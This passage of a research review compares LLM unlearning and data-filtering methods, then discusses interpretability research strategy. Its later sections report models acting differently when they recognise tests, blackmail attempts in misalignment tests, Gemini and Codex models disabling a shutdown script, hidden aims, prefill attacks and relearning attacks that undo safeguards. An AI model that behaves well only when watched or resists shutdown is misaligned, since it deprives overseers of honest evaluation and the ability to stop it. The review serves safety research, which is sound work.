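| "I don't know", plain fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.2 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
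| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

Including privacy in the evaluation moved gradient difference from first place to last. The method made the forgotten answers less probable than they would be in a model that had never seen them, and such unusually low probabilities can reveal that a text was in the forget set.

The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its forgetting and ability scores is 0.47. Six of the eight methods score higher than that, even though the retrained model is the reference standard, so the ranking without privacy rewards forgetting too much.

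The ranking with privacy also has a problem. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and retained ability alone, because a real developer would have no retrained model for measuring privacy. This favored settings that forget too much. A gentler version of gradient difference might have scored much better on privacy, but the tuning procedure didn't take privacy into account. The table is therefore good evidence that SimNPO is a safer choice for a developer who can't measure privacy, but weaker evidence that its loss is better than a well-chosen amount of gradient difference.

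The methods differ little in compute. RMU can use the least, since it needs only the layers up to the one it alters, and no method uses twice as much as gradient difference. A run on this model takes about 15 minutes, so at $2 per chip-hour the 27 runs cost around $14. Engineers' time and collecting a good retain set would cost far more than the difference in compute between losses.

Researchers have kept adding to these losses. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) combines SimNPO with a term that shapes the model's internal representations. This had the best overall score on the news half of MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, although it made the model forget slightly too much.

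### Knowledge editing and sparse autoencoders

Knowledge editing, a separate line of research, changes single facts in a model, such as the name of a president. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, pointed out that it can also be used for unlearning if the new "fact" is a refusal. They tested five editing methods, including AlphaEdit and WISE. AlphaEdit makes a small change to the weights, only in directions that should not affect other knowledge. WISE stores its edits in a side memory.

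Each score below is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on retained questions, plus 1 minus the same overlap on forgotten questions. A perfect method would score 2. A method that does nothing or ruins the model scores about 1.

| Method | Pre-trained facts, Llama-2 | Pre-trained facts, Mistral | Fine-tuned facts, Llama-2 | Fine-tuned facts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
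| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline, especially for facts from pre-training. The table supports this for Llama-2 but not for Mistral, where gradient difference scored highest. For fine-tuned facts, a plain gradient method or DPO scored highest on both models. Gradient difference had an advantage over the editing methods because, unlike them, it trained on retained questions. The forget sets were small, with 40 questions for pre-trained facts and 20 for fine-tuned ones.

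Simple overlap with the correct answer, the kind of measure Li and colleagues used, is imperfect. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on a set of facts and 30 without them, then checked how well various metrics separated the two groups. Overlap had an AUROC of only 0.79, while a metric comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers reached 0.95.

ROME and MEMIT, two older editing methods, left the models unusable when they had to edit many questions one at a time. Li and colleagues greatly improved the results with little extra effort by joining five questions into one and editing them together, which is possible because every question can have the same refusal as its answer. The scores rose to 1.62 and 1.63, about level with AlphaEdit's 1.64 on the same 80 questions and slightly above gradient difference's 1.60.

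Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to hide knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for latents that are often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on general text. They set each of these latents to a fixed negative value whenever it became active.

One latent responded to text about natural selection and mutation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model still chose the correct answer with a probability above 0.99 when this latent was set to zero. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with the same confidence and barely affected its predictions on general web text.

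Covering the whole subject took 10 to 20 latents and did more damage. On Gemma-2-2B, this method removed as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU but reduced accuracy more on unrelated questions about history, geography and computing. It did less harm than RMU to the model's predictions on web text. Farrell and colleagues conclude that either SAEs or the intervention method would need to improve a lot. RMU needs no SAE, and it changes the weights, so its effects remain when someone downloads the model. The SAE method only alters activations while the model runs. The title of *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a more hopeful claim for this kind of intervention, but no version of clamping changes the weights.

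RMU's good scores also look suspicious because one of the Gemma models answered "A" to 62 percent of the dangerous questions after RMU, compared with 25 percent before. We wouldn't expect that shift if the model were just like one that had never learned the subject.

### Why rephrasing and later training change the ranking

Unlearning methods train on particular questions and answers, so a model may learn only to avoid certain wordings and still reveal the fact when the question is rephrased. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions that Llama-2 had been made to forget. Overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference, from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit. Rephrasing thus moved WISE from slightly better than gradient difference to slightly worse. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing raised some scores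 tenfold.

Later training is a harder test of unlearning. A short round of unlearning may only weakly suppress knowledge that took far longer to learn, and a little further training undoes the suppression. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models relearned the facts faster than a model that had never seen them. Even compressing a model's weights to save memory can bring some of the knowledge back.

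Retraining a model on facts it has unlearned may simply teach it those facts again, so their return doesn't prove that they were still in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that avoids this problem. Researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80 percent of them and ask about the other 20 percent. They choose the two groups so that one reveals as little as possible about the other. If the model then answers correctly about the held-out facts, it must still have contained them.

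Ataee and Triantafillou used eleven methods to remove WMDP knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then gave each resulting model a fixed amount of further training. RMU cut accuracy on the dangerous questions by 48 percent and on neighbouring subjects, such as college biology, by 28 percent. The further training then raised accuracy on the dangerous questions by 27 percentage points. These figures imply that accuracy on those questions started at about 56 percent, fell to about 29 percent after RMU, and returned to about 56 percent. NPO and SimNPO removed less knowledge than RMU, and the accuracy lost under them also returned.

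Gradient ascent and gradient difference recovered by at most about 1 point, but this isn't evidence of durable forgetting, because both had badly damaged the model. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects had fallen by 57 and 59 percent, slightly more than on the dangerous questions, and general text had become at least hundreds of times less predictable to the model. Three specialised methods, ATU, RSV and Obliviate, also showed almost no recovery, because they had left accuracy on the dangerous questions within 1 percent of the original model's.

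Gradient difference did far less harm in the tests by Dorna and colleagues, so its failure here may come partly from its settings. The task may also contribute. TOFU tests whether a model can forget facts it learned in a brief round of fine-tuning, while WMDP tests whether it can forget a subject spread across its pre-training data. A method that works on TOFU may therefore be unlikely to work on WMDP.

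Whether any simple method holds up in these tests depends on who controls the system. A filter on the company's own servers sits outside the model, so retraining the model doesn't remove it. An output filter can also catch a forbidden answer however the user worded the question, though a filter that searches for names misses answers that leave the name out. Prompts are less reliable, since users can talk the model out of following them. Neither prompts nor filters help once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. In these tests, no method that changes a finished model's weights, plain or elaborate, both removed the knowledge durably and left the model usable.

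### Keeping the facts out of the training data

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can filter its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, and treated any document with at least two of these terms as suspect. One version of the filter discarded all suspect documents, about 8 percent of the total. Another checked them with a small text classifier first and kept many of them.

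The table shows the model's accuracy when it chooses between four answers and when it judges each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives about 25 percent in both cases.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List of terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

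The simple list kept out the knowledge about as well as the two-stage filter. The classifier helped by saving harmless documents, and general ability was about 2 points higher with it. These gaps come from single training runs, so some may be noise. The remaining multiple-choice score may partly reflect test-taking tricks, since the filtered models did no better than guessing when they couldn't compare the options.

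Building and running the two-stage filter took 2.6×10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of the 3.1×10²² used to train the model. About half of those operations generated examples for the classifier, so the percentage should fall for a larger model trained on the same data. The relative overhead is larger in chip time. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 14 percent of the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost $7,200.

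O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an elaborate method applied after training. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on harmful text and preserves them on harmless text. The two approaches did about equally well in ordinary tests, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopedia articles. The filtered models didn't regain the knowledge from that training, and they substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject itself. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

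The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, then trained their own model on those versions, hoping to mislead it. This more elaborate method gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the model's score on dangerous biology.

A filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them in the prompt or the model can search for them. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given the facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

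Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behavior. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and after safety training they sometimes resist attacks less well than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific technique appears in a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on any particular fact.

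Filtering is cheap only if it happens before training, because a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model would have to pay for the whole training run again.

### Privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

For privacy, the choice of method depends on what a company owes someone who asks for deletion. Li and colleagues link unlearning to the right to be forgotten under European and Californian law. A filter on a person's name can stop a chatbot from discussing them within a day, but the company then has to keep a growing list of people who asked to be forgotten, and a refusal to discuss someone suggests that they are on it. If the company must remove the data's influence, retraining without that data is the only method here that clearly does so. Thaker and colleagues argue that neither fine-tuning nor filtering has conclusively met this requirement, and suggest using a prompt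 as a stopgap until the company can update the model. A company can avoid most of the extra cost of retraining by saving up requests for its next scheduled training run.

Copyright complaints can concern a model's output or its training. If the complaint is that a chatbot prints passages from a novel, a filter that compares answers with the protected text addresses the problem directly without harming the model's other abilities. Unlearning is harder to justify here, because the model should usually still be able to discuss the book. If the complaint is that the developer used the book at all, suppressing the passages doesn't undo that use, and the developer would have to train without the book.

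Dangerous knowledge is spread over many documents, so deleting particular texts from a finished model doesn't achieve much. For a model available only through a company's servers, the output classifiers described earlier are a better use of resources than unlearning, and RMU or circuit breaking can serve as an extra layer. Filtering the pre-training data also lets the company give only approved biologists access to a database of the missing facts. For a model with public weights, filtering before training is the best-supported choice, since it is the only method here that both held up against extensive later training and left the model useful.

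## Whether research should start from the cheapest method

The comparisons so far help someone choose a method to use now. Choosing what to research is harder, because a method that loses today may improve enough to justify the work. Potts (2025) recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

### DeepMind's change of direction

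Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, SAEs should already make something new possible. They therefore tested them on detecting harmful intent, a task where they thought SAEs had an edge, but a linear probe did better. When they published these results in March 2025, they announced that the team would put less effort into basic SAE research.

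That result alone would not have changed the team's plans, but other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detection, unlearning and steering. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow settings or simple concepts. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform baselines. It kept SAEs as one tool among several, and suggested that future work should study why they fail or reduce the compute needed to train them, and focus less on small improvements in reconstructing activations.

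In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applied the same thinking to the team's whole programme. The team had hoped to work out completely how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. It now planned to work directly on problems it considered critical to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The team advises spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before building anything more complex, an approach it calls method minimalism. It welcomes complex methods that demonstrably work, but every added part brings another setting to tune and more code that can go wrong. This matters most on the largest models, where experiments are slow and expensive.

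### Proxy tasks

Researchers need a way to measure success before they can tell whether a cheap method has failed, and success is difficult to measure when the real goal concerns future models. Google DeepMind calls the real goal a North Star and the measurable stand-in a proxy task. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task would be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident of reaching the North Star.

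For much of 2024, the team instead measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt a model's activations. New designs improved the score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the post, Nanda admits he learned little in the first half of that year. The team made faster progress once it asked what SAEs could do, and it learned that they were more useful for discovering new concepts than for working with known ones.

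Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one experiment that the team praises, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. One weakness of the test was that the investigators could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could help them a lot.

Researchers who follow their curiosity can start without a proxy task, but the team wants them to look for one after a fixed period, ideally two weeks. The task can be as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do and checking the prediction. If they can't find one, the team advises them to move on or to extend the period only once.

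### What the case studies support

Google DeepMind's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs, which many researchers had worked on for years, did not beat this vector.

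This is good evidence that a very simple vector can be useful, but weaker evidence for starting from a proxy task, because the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks help confirm a finding but do little to help reach it.

The 8 percent figure is also hard to interpret. The vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened. But several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested for. We therefore can't tell from the model's silence about tests which vector reveals how it would really behave.

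The team's second example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal when it was told that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may hold only for Gemini.

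A third project ended with a more elaborate method. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it. The usual remedy would be better data, but the task's rules didn't allow them to change the data. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the parts of the activations that represented the unwanted concept. The rules of a proxy task can therefore affect how elaborate the winning method is.

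### Whether good ideas show promise early

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader named Richard objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Richard agreed that it might, but only with luck.

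The post accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its authors disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue only that the field now has too much of it, because many researchers prefer it. They also admit that they can't easily tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to the post with the story of Galileo, who improved the Dutch spyglass from about 3-fold to 20-fold magnification. The Venetian Senate valued it for spotting distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, Bau added that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling. With that detail, the story also fits DeepMind's advice fairly well, since Galileo used an existing tool to study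 an important question and got a clear answer. Such stories are also a biased sample, because people soon forget curiosity that leads nowhere.

Much of the disagreement is over whether good ideas show promise early. Suppose that one idea in 20 is good, and that a researcher's time costs $8,000 for a two-week trial and $104,000 for six months. Pursuing every idea for six months costs about $2.1 million for each good one. If 80 percent of good ideas and no bad ones look promising after two weeks, dropping the unpromising ideas then reduces this to about $300,000. If only 5 percent of good ideas look promising that soon, the cost rises to about $3.3 million.

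In this example, early checks save money as long as at least 8 percent of good ideas pass them. That threshold is low, but the calculation treats all good ideas as equally valuable. If the slowest ones are worth a hundred times as much as the others, a laboratory that drops them loses most of the value. Richard is in effect claiming that they are. The DeepMind team allows more time for inherently slow work, such as developing new architectures.

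### Whether measured tasks crowd out understanding

The blogger yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that DeepMind's approach combines two competing goals, learning how a model works and improving a chosen measurement. Studying activations takes extra resources, but researchers who do it have to compete with methods that ignore activations. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned something from them.

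The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the descriptions may include things the activations don't contain. yogesh concludes that the method fails as an explanation and might also fail as a safety monitor.

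When an operator chooses a monitor, the extra cost of using activations belongs in the comparison. In research, Google DeepMind already considers baselines crucial for a project that proposes a method, but asks a project that aims at understanding mainly for a correct prediction that isn't trivial. Testing predictions could also catch false descriptions. If the autoencoder describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, removing the signs of a test from the prompt should change the description, and perhaps the model's behaviour. The objection is stronger for funding, since a manager can compare benchmark scores much more easily than the value of two insights.

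*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of full understanding. It compares simple methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

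The same post points to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it does so in small models specially trained to have few connections, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not direct.

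A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. A researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network to be certain of even one answer. This is a strong argument against promising complete understanding of leading models, but a weaker one against studying small models, which could reveal recurring patterns that help with larger ones.

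Potts argues that interpretability has already been useful in ways its critics overlook. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to, and used it to design a classifier that beat the previous best. Later, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a model that continue repeated patterns) led to better versions of a rival architecture. Studies of how models represent the position of each word helped make much longer inputs possible.

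These examples are all about improving models, and some depend on a broad definition of interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis of how networks behave, which would presumably cover the DeepMind team's reading of Gemini's reasoning. In August 2025, Potts had no success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

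### Whether today's tasks can stand in for harder ones

Linear probes did well at detecting harmful requests partly because the Google DeepMind team had thousands of labelled examples. Labelled examples of a capable model hiding its aims are scarce, because the labeller has to know what those aims are. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark where models write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They add that it would be reasonable not to study lie detection at all until researchers find better natural examples. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's new direction, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal.

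Scarce labels alone are not a reason to prefer an SAE. In the study of 113 tasks by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain even with very few training examples, and the vector for Sonnet 4.5 needed only one pair of prompts. Having the wrong kind of examples is a more serious problem, because a probe trained on clumsy lies may learn to detect clumsiness. An unsupervised method might find a concept nobody thought to label, but someone still has to check that it indicates deception.

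That check requires real cases, however elaborate the method. If a detector catches all of n independent cases, the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate is

0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all 10 known examples of a model hiding its aims, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 74 percent, so it could still miss about a quarter of new ones. With 100 examples, the bound rises to 97 percent. Future models may also hide their aims differently.

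Some cheap methods may also stop working as models improve. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The DeepMind team reports that these attacks were the best available way to extract secret knowledge. One commenter expects more capable models to notice and resist them, and suggests teaching a current model about the attacks to see whether methods that use activations then do better. This experiment could show whether the lead of prefill attacks is likely to last.

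### Incentives to tune and publish

Published comparisons are an imperfect guide to which methods deserve more research, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. This may help explain why a simple steering vector did much worse in AXBENCH than a similar one did after thorough tuning, and why three papers on imitating best-of-n each reported results that favoured its own method. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit their method.

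Unpublished failures add to the bias. Suppose many teams each compare a new method once with an equally good baseline, and publish only if the new method wins. If the difference between two runs is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average published lead is about 0.8σ. On the GPQA science test, where σ is about 2.1 points, a method no better than the baseline would appear in print to be about 1.7 points better on average.

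It is unclear how many failures go unpublished in this field, but there are signs that some do. Smith and colleagues released their negative results as informal notes because they did not think the material would make a good paper. A commenter thanking Nanda for the December post wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a related problem. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and stricter tests make results look less impressive, so few people want to write papers that use them.

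Critics have incentives too, because a finding that a simple baseline beats a famous technique attracts attention. That gives them little reason to tune the famous technique well. This is less of a concern with the DeepMind result, since the team had expected SAEs to win. Trying simple methods first may also reduce the bias, because researchers who do so don't yet have a method of their own to defend.

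### Where other laboratories invest

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year has shifted towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

OpenAI has kept at least one longer-term project, its work on specially trained sparse models, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls "a very ambitious bet". It is also turning to outside specialists, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists Goodfire among four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI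 also considered buying Goodfire, and OpenAI's leaders held talks with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. This suggests that explanations of a model's behaviour have become very valuable to OpenAI, but not that elaborate methods are the best way to get them. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that developers can build advanced AI that people understand, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in that view.

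One of Anthropic's reasons for its shift complicates DeepMind's advice. Lindsey reports growing concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown, but may not be enough for models like these.

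Probes and steering vectors also need few resources and don't depend on what a model writes, so a researcher can still begin with simple methods. But the DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on SAEs alone, which gives some idea of how long it can take to develop and test a new technique. A laboratory that waits for every simple method to fail before it starts on alternatives may not have them ready in time.
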